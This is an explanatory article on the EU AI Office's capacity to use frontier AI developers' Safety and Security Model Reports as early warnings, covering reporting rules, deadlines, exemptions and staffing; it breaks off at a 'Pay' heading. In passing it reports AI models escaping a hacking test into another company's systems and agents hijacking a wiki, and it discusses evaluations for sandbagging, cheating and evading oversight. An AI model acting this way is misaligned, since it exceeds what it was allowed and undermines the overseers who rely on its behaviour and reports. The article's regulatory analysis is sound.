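# Can the EU AI Office read frontier AI developers' safety reports well enough to act on a warning?

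## The AI Office, its powers and the case for reports as warnings

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The European Union (EU) adopted the Act in 2024. A company that builds one of the most advanced models and offers it in the EU (a developer, or "provider" in the Act) must assess the dangers the model poses and answer to the Office for that assessment. Most developers do this through a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report), which follows a format set by the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook from July 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has also had powers to check what developers report and to act on it. It is much less clear whether the Office can read the reports well enough to use those powers in time.

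### A directorate of the Commission

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places the Office within the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), the Commission's department for digital policy. Despite its name, the Office lacks the independence of a free-standing agency such as the European Medicines Agency. It works to DG CNECT's annual management plan and draws its officials from DG CNECT's staff. Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) described its creation as the restructuring of an existing department.

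The Commission therefore takes the biggest decisions, while the Office investigates possible breaches and helps prepare those decisions. A fine on an American AI company would come from the same institution that negotiates trade with the United States.

The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units and two advisers. The AI Safety unit (A.3 in DG CNECT's numbering) oversees the evaluation and testing of general-purpose models, particularly the riskiest ones, according to Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024). The Regulation and Compliance unit handles investigations and sanctions, according to *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* (2024), a summary by the law firm Soulier Avocats. So the people best placed to spot something worrying in a Model Report work in a different unit from those who would build a legal case on it. Both units can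 get help from the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

Much of the rest of the Office works to get Europeans to build and use more AI. The founding decision tasks the Office with supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contributing to the Union's competitiveness, and there are units for robotics, innovation, health and "societal good". This work can conflict with enforcement, which involves looking for reasons to slow a product down or take it off the market. Many government departments have a similar double mandate, and it doesn't show that the Office will be lenient. But an official who reads a report and wants to raise the alarm will do so inside a directorate that also has adoption targets to meet.

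### Which models, and which duties

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. A model that only reads X-rays doesn't qualify. Whether a model counts as general-purpose is usually judged by the amount of computation used to train it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the threshold at 10^23 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication).

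A model with systemic risk is one advanced enough that it could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower mark. The developer can contest this by arguing that its model is well behind the frontier. In a 2025 post on the Code, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, estimated that a training run of this size costs at least millions of dollars, which spares academics and small start-ups. It also thought the threshold too low to single out the true frontier, and noted that the Commission had indicated it would raise the number over time. A low threshold creates work for the AI Office as well as for developers, because it covers more unremarkable models, whose routine reports make an alarming one easier to miss.

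Every developer of a general-purpose model has some paperwork to do, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Article 55 of the Act adds four heavier duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses;
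- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion.

These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over the AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

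Article 55 is short and does not mention a Model Report. The detail comes from the Code of Practice, particularly its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The Code is voluntary. The Paul, Weiss briefing *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* stresses that it creates no new legal obligations and only helps developers meet existing ones. A developer may refuse to sign, as Meta did, and show by other means that it complies with the Act. The AI Futures Project expected the authorities to closely scrutinize any developer that tried this, and so thought signing was in most companies' interest.

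Under the Code, as Verfassungsblog describes it, the developer identifies the risks, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and then judges whether its own model stays within that level. The main check on a developer that is too lenient with itself is that its tests and risk estimates must be "at least state-of-the-art", which ties each company to the best practice of its peers. The AI Futures Project hoped that one company's improvement would let the EU demand the same from all the others. That only works if officials know what the best current practice is and can recognise a test that falls short of it. Prović (2025) argued in *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief for the think tank Interface published a week after the Code, that the Code's success would depend on "the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it".

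Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from a developer, and to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a developer to meet its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The day after these powers took effect, the journalist Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

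### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do in some area of risk. A developer bases its claim that a model is safe to sell largely on such tests, which differ a lot in cost and in how much they reveal. The examples here are invented but typical.

The cheapest kind of test is a question set. The tester asks the model several hundred questions on a subject such as virology (for example, which of four mistakes best explains a failed cell culture) and calculates the share it answers correctly. Anyone can repeat the test on the next model and compare the scores. But a model that knows the answers may still be unable to do the work, and once models get nearly everything right, the test can't measure further progress.

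In an agent task, the tester gives the model a computer, some tools and a goal, then leaves it to work through as many steps as it needs. The goal might be to break into a deliberately weak server on a sealed network and bring back a hidden file. The result is closer to what an attacker would care about. Such tests can also go wrong. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* recounts that in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models in-house, the models broke out of the test environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

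A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers might ask a hundred novices to plan the same laboratory procedure, giving half of them the internet and the other half the internet plus the model. Experts then grade the plans without knowing who had the model. If 10 of the 50 people without the model produce a workable plan and 25 of the 50 with it do, the model has raised the success rate from 20% to 50%, an uplift of 30 percentage points. This kind of study probably comes closest to directly answering a regulator's question about whether a model would help people make weapons, but it takes weeks and a lot of money.

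The AI Futures Project reads the Code as requiring developers to go beyond question sets and include open-ended tests, such as uplift studies. On this reading, developers must also examine a model's propensities, for example whether it deliberately does badly in a test to hide what it can do.

### Proof of compliance, or a warning

An official can read a Model Report as proof that the developer has done its duty. The official would then check whether the report covers every risk listed in the Code, whether an outside tester took part, and whether the developer gave reasons where the Code calls for them. A careful lawyer with a checklist can do much of this.

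An official can also read the same pages to find out whether something has changed in the world. Suppose a developer's previous model solved 15% of a set of hard hacking tasks and the new one solves 55%, while the developer's own threshold for stronger safeguards is 70%. Even if the report is complete, punctual and honest, and nobody has broken a rule, a reader who has run such tests would want to know by the next morning what caused the jump and when the developer expects to cross 70%. A late and sloppy report about a mediocre model, by contrast, is a breach of duty but no cause for alarm. An office staffed only to check compliance would pursue the late report and file the first one without asking about the jump.

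Some evidence from outside government suggests that a compliance format is badly suited to finding warnings. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, recently assessed loss-of-control risk with four large AI companies, and one of its evaluators described the experience in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. METR had to justify every question in advance by its connection to the risk, which ruled out open requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. A friend of the evaluator compared it to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" The comparison with the AI Office is imperfect, because METR depended on the companies' goodwill and the Office does not.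 But legal power only helps officials who know what to ask for, and a template drawn up in 2025 can only cover the problems its drafters had thought of.

### Where the case for warnings comes from

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, contributed much to the idea that governments need reports of rising AI capability as an early warning. In 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a few years.

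Kokotajlo's proposals predate the scenario. He and Dean W. Ball, a policy analyst who disagreed with him about a Californian AI safety bill, set out four measures in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (TIME, October 2024). A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan. It would also publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, and its safety case, meaning its argument that the model won't cause a catastrophe. Its employees would have legal protection if they reported dangers. The first measure is closest to a warning because the company would report the capability when it first saw it in the laboratory, which may be well before there is a product. The company would not have to reveal how it achieved the capability, and could stay anonymous.

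In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, in spring 2025, Kokotajlo guessed that a frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before its public announcement, and he expected the gap to grow. (AGI here means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.) He also worried that only a tiny group of executives and officials would read the internal safety reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. He had once opposed openness because he thought it would speed up the race between companies. He changed his mind because he came to think that the race was happening anyway, and that opening up the safety cases would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to bear on them.

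The post on the Code of Practice applied this thinking to EU officials, arguing that they can hire people and prepare if they see capabilities rise in real time. They will probably respond badly if they hear nothing until a company has built a superhuman AI researcher and then get "a midnight phone call asking for help". The group liked the Code for this reason, and singled out its requirement that developers forecast when their models will reach the next level of risk.

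The AI Futures Project's most recent scenario, *AI 2040*, goes much further. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that it would delay superintelligence to 2040, partly by forcing AI companies to be more transparent. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo named "total research transparency" as the scenario's second principle, after buying time, meaning that outsiders would see more or less what the companies' own researchers see. The METR evaluator found this attractive but "a very tall order", since companies would have to give up enormously valuable trade secrets, and expected a more limited arrangement that relies on outside auditors.

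The timelines in these scenarios are uncertain, and the three-to-nine-month figure is a guess by someone with inside experience. But the case for warnings doesn't depend on them, only on governments taking longer to prepare for a dangerous capability than a company takes to build the next model. Kokotajlo wanted at least ten thousand outside researchers to have access to the models that companies use internally, and the public to be able to criticise the safety cases. The EU instead chose a mostly confidential report to one office, where about 40 people work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Confidentiality addresses the objection that openness helps rivals and criminals, but it also means there may be nobody else to catch what those few people miss.

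### Three conditions

A report can work as a warning only if the information reaches the AI Office, someone there understands it, and there is still time to act before the harm occurs or the next model arrives.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A warning won't arrive if the dangerous model never triggers a report. The AI Futures Project saw this as one of the Code's main gaps, because developers don't have to file reports on models they keep in-house and never place on the EU market. It expected companies to keep more of their best models to themselves as AI research became the most profitable use of those models.

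An office can receive every report and still fail to understand them. In a 2025 guest post on the AI Futures blog, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh argued that the US government lacked the technical and strategic expertise to form a detailed picture of AI progress, and that government salaries made it hard to hire people who had it. The AI Office recruits from the same small pool.

Time is the condition that a regulator controls least. OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 escape to the AI Office, but only after the models had broken into another company's systems, so the disclosure could serve as a warning only about the next escape. A Model Report is more likely to arrive before the harm, but the capability it describes may already have existed inside the company for months. In *AI 2027*, the leading company has perhaps a few weeks to decide whether to hand its research over to an AI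 it doesn't understand. An official who needed those weeks to work out what the test scores meant would understand the report too late to act on it.

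## What a Model Report contains and when it arrives

How much warning officials get depends on when the report arrives and what the developer had to put in it. Commitment 7 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter governs both. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker called Model Reports "basically system cards", which are the public documents in which AI companies describe a new model's tests and safeguards. That is roughly right, but companies choose what to put in a system card, while a Model Report has set headings and goes to the AI Office almost unredacted.

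The headings most likely to contain a warning are the reasons for going ahead (Measure 7.2), the test results and six-month outlook (7.3), and the changes to the wider risk landscape (7.5). Some of the others mostly show that the developer followed the procedure.

### The description and the argument

Measure 7.1, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the developer to outline the model's architecture and training, what it can do and tends to do, what it has access to, and how it differs from the company's other models. The developer also lists the versions on sale and supplies the principles the model should follow, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything). Officials need this information to understand the rest of the report, but little of it will cause alarm.

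The developer must also say how it has used the model, including for developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, and readers can easily overlook this item. If the model now does half the work of building its successor, the next jump in ability may come sooner than the last one did, and the test scores later in the report might not show this.

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and to explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For example, a developer might argue that its model is safe to sell because it loses track during any hacking task that would take a skilled person more than a day, and because filters stop nearly all harmful requests. That argument would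 fail if somebody found a way to keep the model on track for longer or to get around the filters. An official can watch for both without the developer's help.

The developer has to update the report when one of these conditions comes true. Naming precise conditions therefore creates work for the developer, while writing "if the model's capabilities increase significantly" commits it to very little. The AI Office can recognize vague conditions without running a test, so they are probably the easiest thing for it to object to.

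Some developers' safety rules also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider exceeding its normal limits because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe model. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A Model Report that relied on one would give two reasons for alarm, since the developer would be admitting that its own model exceeds its normal limits and claiming that a competitor's model may be unsafe.

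Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office still lacks an important kind of evidence, because nobody compels developers to disclose, as decisions, what they take "safe" to mean, which test they count as conclusive and when they stop testing. This seems partly right. Measure 7.2 does cover the final decision to proceed, and Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the Office on request. But an official would have to suspect that some earlier choice made a difference before making that request.

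### The evidence

Most of the report comes from Measure 7.3. The developer must include all test results relevant to understanding the model's risks, and explain what the tasks were, how it scored them and how it brought out the model's full ability. It compares the model's scores with human scores where they exist. It also describes its safeguards against misuse and theft. This description is mostly compliance material, although the developer must disclose the limits of the safeguards against misuse.

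The developer must also compare the risk with all safeguards in place to the risk from the model's full capabilities without them. I expect a good reader to turn to this comparison early, since it helps distinguish a model that can't do much harm from one that is safe only because a filter blocks harmful uses. If a developer's previous model was the first kind and its new one is the second, that is an important change, even if both reports rate the risk "acceptable".

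For each relevant evaluation, the developer must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five are enough to show an official what a test looks like, and perhaps whether the model failed because the task was hard or because its tools broke, but too few to catch rare behaviour reliably. If a model cheats in 5% of its runs, the chance that five random samples include a cheating run is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With 50 samples it would be about 92%. The developer must send a larger set if the Office asks for one. The developer must also include any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, but it judges which runs those are.

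The last part of Measure 7.3 requires the developer to describe how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI, and how future models may differ in what they can do and tend to do. Officials could learn about a capability from this description before it exists, which they can't do from test results. However, the description only has to be "high-level", and such plans may change, according to the chapter's preamble. A developer could probably satisfy the wording with a paragraph that would fit any company's model.

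Measure 7.4 requires the developer to include any available reports from independent external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and to explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it must explain that too. It may go without them if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, found nobody qualified. The explanations document compliance, but an outside report that contradicts the developer's own scores would be among the most useful things in the file. The supply of such reports isn't secure. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, would not get to test new models from either company.

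Measure 7.5 looks beyond the model itself. The official text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), calls for information on "material changes in the systemic risk landscape" and gives four examples:

- scaling laws (regular relationships between, say, computation and performance) that suggest new ways to improve models;
- new architectures that materially advance efficiency or ability;
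- signs that safeguards may work less well, such as a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) that humans find harder to read;
- training techniques that make it easier to spread a training run over many sites.

Reporting an efficiency gain could matter more than any single score. Suppose a new architecture needs only a tenth of the computation for the same ability. A model that would have taken 5 × 10^25 operations to train would then take 5 × 10^24, so another company could build it and stay below the Act's threshold. The report on the first model may be the Office's only notice of the change, but a company has the strongest commercial reasons to say little about this kind of discovery.

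### A model released on 1 September 2026

Measure 7.7 requires signatories to give the AI Office access to the report by the time they place the model on the market, "without redactions, unless they are required by national security laws". This is a big improvement on the terms METR had to accept, but the exception may still cover some of the worst dangers. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a public summary of the company's own rules released in May, notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. If an American company found that its model helped with such work, American law might prevent it from sharing the details with the AI Office.

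A developer that asks for more time may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report without delay. The table shows these deadlines for an invented model. It also covers the developer's Safety and Security Framework, the company-wide rulebook that contains its risk tiers and its forecasts of when it will reach the next tier.

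| Date | What the developer does | What the AI Office can read |
|---|---|---|
| By 4 August 2026 | Starts its main tests, if it allows the 20 business days that the Code treats as appropriate for most of them | A notice that the model is in development |
| 18 August | Has its Framework approved internally, at the latest | No new document yet |
| 25 August | Gives the Office the Framework, if it approved it on the last permitted day | Risk tiers and forecasts |
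| 1 September | Releases the model | The full report, or an interim one |
| 22 September | Delivers the full report, if it delayed | Test results, samples and the six-month outlook |
| 1 March 2027 | Delivers an update, unless an exemption applies | New results and a list of changes |

The interim report need only contain the material from Measures 7.2 and 7.5, which cover the argument for release and the changes to the risk landscape. The Office may therefore have the developer's conclusion without the test results behind it for up to three weeks, while customers are already using the model. In the earlier example of a model whose score on hard hacking tasks rises from 15% to 55%, an official might first see the two scores on 22 September, though the developer's staff could have seen them in August. If Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months between a capability and its announcement is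 right, the capability would date from between December 2025 and June 2026.

The grace period is sensible because a company finishing a launch may well need time to write up its results properly, and a hurried report could be worse than a late one. But the drafters could have required the headline scores in the interim report with little extra work for anybody. If the Office wants warnings, it could ask companies to include those scores as a sign of good faith.

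### Updates, and when a developer can skip them

Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its Model Report after release if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". This could happen because one of the listed conditions was met, because the model gained new tools or further training, or because people started using it differently. Better test methods can also be grounds for an update if they cast doubt on earlier results.

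A serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model" can also give a signatory reason to review its Model Report. The Code's glossary defines the term broadly enough to include another company's model. On a plain reading, the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 therefore gave every signatory with a comparable model a reason to review its own report. There is no public record of whether any of them did.

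When the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and the update before the change reaches the market, but the Office may receive the update later. If the developer approves an update on Monday 28 September and switches on the new tools the next day, it has until 5 October, five business days after approval, to submit the update. The grace period of 15 business days also applies to updates, and if it runs on top of the five days, the full text could arrive on 26 October. For changes that the developer discovers rather than makes, the Code only calls for an update within "a reasonable amount of time".

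On top of this, signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. There are three exemptions.

Under the Code, a developer can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what it can do, what it tends to do and what it has access to) have not changed since the last report. OpenAI's framework more loosely commits the company to "determine whether to update" every six months, and treats an update as unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". That sentence omits propensities and affordances. A model that had become more inclined to deceive its users without becoming more capable would need an update under the Code, but perhaps not under OpenAI's wording. OpenAI does promise elsewhere in the framework to update a report if its case for the model's safety is seriously weakened, and the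 full document it gives the Office may be stricter than the public summary. The Office should still ask which wording OpenAI's staff follow.

A developer can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. This avoids pointless work on a model that is about to be surpassed. In the worked example, a developer planning to release a successor on 22 March 2027 could skip the update due on 1 March. With the grace period, the successor's test results might not reach the Office until the middle of April, nearly seven months after the previous set. If the launch slips, the Code sets no new date for the skipped update.

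The last exemption, for "similarly safe or safer" models, is the most complicated. The developer picks a reference model that it knows well and has no reason to think unacceptably risky. It must then meet three tests for each risk:

- it foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk;
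- it knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A developer that meets these conditions for every risk still files a Model Report when it releases the model, with a justification of the comparison. But it does not need independent external evaluators, six-month updates or a public summary. This is reasonable for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, and it saves officials from reading the same analysis twice.

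The exemption has two weak points. Developers may disregard "minor increases" in capability that don't materially raise the risk, and an exempted model can later serve as a reference model once it has been through the full assessment and the Office has its report. Five successive models that score 40, 42, 44, 46 and 48 might each look similar to the one before. The requirement to allow for measurement error and consider other grounds for concern should stop a careful developer from using the exemption repeatedly in this way, but no rule in the appendix forbids it.

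Models on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can also serve as references, even though the Office may never have received a report on them. The European Commission says the Act's duties for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 start in August 2027. Until then, a developer could compare a new model with an older one that the Office knows only from the developer's account.

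### What never reaches the Office as a Model Report

Commitment 7 does not require developers to wait for the Office to approve a release, or even for an official to open the Model Report. The Office can restrict or withdraw a model afterwards, but by then it would be taking the model away from paying customers. The Code lets a developer send a draft a month early but doesn't reward it for doing so.

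Models that a company uses only internally are a larger gap, as the AI Futures Project warned. The chapter does cover managing risks across a model's whole life, including development, and signatories promise lighter tests during that period. The Commission also expects a company to notify it when the company knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. But the full assessment and the report are not due until the model goes on the market. OpenAI's framework applies to models the company has released, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model evading the company's oversight. A model that OpenAI used only to speed up its own research might therefore first appear in the report on a model it sells, as a line under Measure 7.1 about how the company built that model.

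A developer that hasn't signed the Code has no set headings to fill in. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must still report its measures to the AI Office, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with those in the Code. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Office could get the same facts this way, but officials would have to ask for the samples, the outlook and the conditions for failure one by one, then put the answers into a form they can compare with the other reports.

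The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which still commits it to Model Reports. Meta is not on the list, and Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it still had not signed by the end of July 2026.

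None of the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, appears there either. Their record is also discouraging on a simpler duty, publishing a summary of their training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* looked for these summaries and found one from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. The group noted that observers had compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the larger American models. If that comparison is right, a model near the frontier could be on sale in the EU while the Office knows little more about it than any customer does.

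Signatories can also withdraw from the Code at any time. A company that found the reports too revealing could leave, but the Act would still require it to explain its risks to the Office, and its departure would raise questions.

### How many reports, and how good

The number of Model Reports the AI Office has received is not public. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says only that the Office has "received information" since August 2025 and has held technical compliance dialogues with developers to improve their practices. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) mentions model reporting among the company's practices but does not say how many reports the company has filed.

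The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many reports the Office will receive, because many of the 21 companies don't build models near the frontier. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter said they had assumed only 5 to 15 developers would have these duties. If ten developers each released three covered models a year, the Office would receive up to 30 reports, plus updates. The number could be lower because developers may cover several closely related models in one report. Outsiders can't work out the number by counting published summaries, because developers need to publish one only where it helps to assess or reduce the risks.

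The Commission has not published an assessment of the Model Reports' quality either. Its closest public comment was about incident reports, which are separate documents. After OpenAI reported that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Regnier would not say when OpenAI's report had arrived.

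Some early Model Reports were probably incomplete with the Office's permission. When the Code came out, the European Commission told signatories that it would treat them as acting in good faith even if they did not fulfil every commitment immediately. That was fair to companies that had only just received the rules, but it also means that the first reports may have the most gaps, and officials would measure any later jump against those reports.

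## Who reads the reports: staff, pay and recruitment

About 40 people work in the AI Safety unit, though published counts differ slightly. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the unit, Agence Europe reported. In late July, Stan (2026) put the unit at 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The New York Times put it at about 40 in September, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, published by the Future of Life Institute.

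A gap of five or so people could easily come from counting trainees, staff on leave or experts on loan from national governments in one total and not in another. A few people may also have left between the counts. A more useful number is the combined size of the two units that do most to enforce the Act, AI Safety and Regulation and Compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put it at 71 people at the start of August. That is roughly half of the Office. It leaves 35 people for compliance on Stan's count, or 30 at most on Virkkunen's.

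ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story from 31 July, seems not to fit these figures. It described the Office as expanding with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. If those 38 had just been added to the 71, the two units would have had well over 100 staff, and the September count could be right only if most of the newcomers had joined the compliance side. The 38 are more likely to be the roughly 40 posts that Politis reported the Commission was planning for 2027. Readers who thought 38 new people had already started in the two units probably overestimated their current staff by about half.

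The Office has grown more slowly than the Commission planned. In February 2024 Euronews (2024) reported a plan for some 100 staff, 80 from outside and 20 from elsewhere in the Commission, with no extra money in the EU's long-term budget for 2021–2027. By May the plan had grown to more than 140 staff, all of whom were expected to be in place when work began on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In early 2025 critics writing in the European Business Review counted only about 85, of whom around 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. That September Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported more than 125, with another 35 due by the end of the year, which would have made 160. Virkkunen's "more than 140" came six months after that deadline, so the Office probably missed it. The Office reached the size announced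 for its opening day between one and two years late.

### What the staff know

Most of the AI Safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", according to Virkkunen. The unit has just over 40 people, so that means at least 21 and possibly many more. Her emphasis on cybersecurity partly reflects the question she was answering. After revelations about Mythos, an Anthropic model with dangerous hacking abilities, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the Parliament, had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules.

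Security engineers can judge some parts of a Model Report, such as whether a hacking test was hard, whether the tester gave the model sensible tools and whether the developer's protection against theft would stop a serious attacker. But they may not be able to tell whether a laboratory plan written by a model would work, or whether a model that did badly on a task was hiding what it could do. Virkkunen's answer does not show how many people in the unit could judge those questions.

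The unit has hired some people with strong backgrounds in these areas. Transformer names Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, who was the unit's first member; Simon Möller, who came from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who came from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Commission also recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the Office in two rounds in 2024. A handful of people who have run such tests themselves can teach the others what to look for, but relying on so few makes the unit vulnerable to departures. At least two members of the Office moved to the UK institute in 2025, and losing two of the most experienced people could hurt the unit far more than the headcount suggests.

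### The 2026 recruitment call

The Commission opened its latest hiring round in July 2026. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026) estimates about 40 jobs for contract agents over 2027, mainly in the AI Safety and the Regulation and Compliance units. Contract agents are fixed-term staff, not permanent officials. If the Commission fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will grow from 71 people to about 111.

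Only some of the new staff will read test results. The call covers technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, but does not divide the posts among them. The operations specialists would sort incoming messages from developers, follow up on requests and flag "inconsistencies or missed deadlines". This is useful for spotting warnings, because somebody has to notice if a developer promised an update in March and nothing arrived. Having scientific experts track those deadlines would waste their time.

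The technology profile has ten specialisms. They include

- AI safety specialists, with experience of model evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and ways of monitoring models;
- security specialists, who know how to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how to assess its hacking abilities;
- risk-area specialists in loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers;
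- experts in strategic foresight and quantitative analysis, including AI capability trends;
- audit and compliance specialists, who compare models with what the rules require.

This is a good list for an office that wants warnings as well as proof of compliance. The foresight experts are especially useful because people who follow capability trends are more likely to ask why a score has jumped from 15% to 55%. But the list covers ten specialisms, and if half of the 40 jobs went to technology specialists, there would be only two people for each specialism, spread over two units.

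The first uncertainty is funding. The posts depend on the EU's budget for 2027 and its long-term budget for 2028–2034, and the EU had agreed neither when the call came out. The Commission can postpone or cancel the hiring. The long-term budget matters even to someone who starts in January 2027, because any extension of a one-year contract would begin in 2028. A candidate with another offer has to decide whether to wait for a post that may be cancelled.

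The contracts last one year at first and can be extended to six years in total. The six-year limit probably deters few researchers who are used to fixed-term university contracts. The one-year start is a bigger obstacle, because someone who leaves a permanent job in Munich and moves a family to Brussels has no guarantee of work twelve months later. Short stays also make it harder for the Office to spot changes between reports. Someone who has read a developer's last three reports will notice if the fourth drops a test without mentioning it, while a newcomer would have to compare the documents to find out.

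Applicants must be citizens of an EU country, which excludes most people at the leading American companies, as well as British researchers. In Transformer's article, Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, called the pool of AI talent with European nationality "very small" and said that many of them had moved to the United States or preferred London and Paris to Brussels. The Office is also under pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this was an implicit political wish rather than a hard rule, but it could still slow hiring if, for example, the best three candidates for biosecurity were all German.

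The language requirement does less harm. Applicants need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. English still counts, so a Polish or Spanish engineer who has worked in English meets the requirement. The rule mainly excludes people who speak only English, such as an Irish researcher without usable Irish or French, and there are probably few of them.

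Candidates must also pass a general multiple-choice test run by the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), the EU's recruitment body, before the Commission can hire them, but they can apply before passing it. To apply, they register in EPSO's database and fill in a separate form for the AI Office by 8 September 2026. When a post becomes vacant, the Commission searches its files for the best matches and may invite them to the test, an interview or both, but an invitation doesn't commit it to offering a job.

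This is ordinary public-sector recruitment for a paralegal, but when the candidate has spent five years designing tests of AI deception, the general test reveals little that matters to the Office and adds another step at which it could lose them. Someone who applied on the last day would wait almost four months for a post starting at the beginning of 2027, and nearly sixteen for one starting at the end of that year. In the earlier example of a model released on 1 September 2026, someone starting at the end of 2027 would arrive well after the first report and the update due six months later.

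At one point, the call describes the database as a list of people who want to work for the "Platforms directorate", a different part of the same department. The drafters apparently reused an older call for staff to police social media and other online platforms. The error does no harm, but it might make the AI Office seem a less appealing employer to a machine-learning researcher who has also received a personal message from a laboratory's recruiter.

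### Pay

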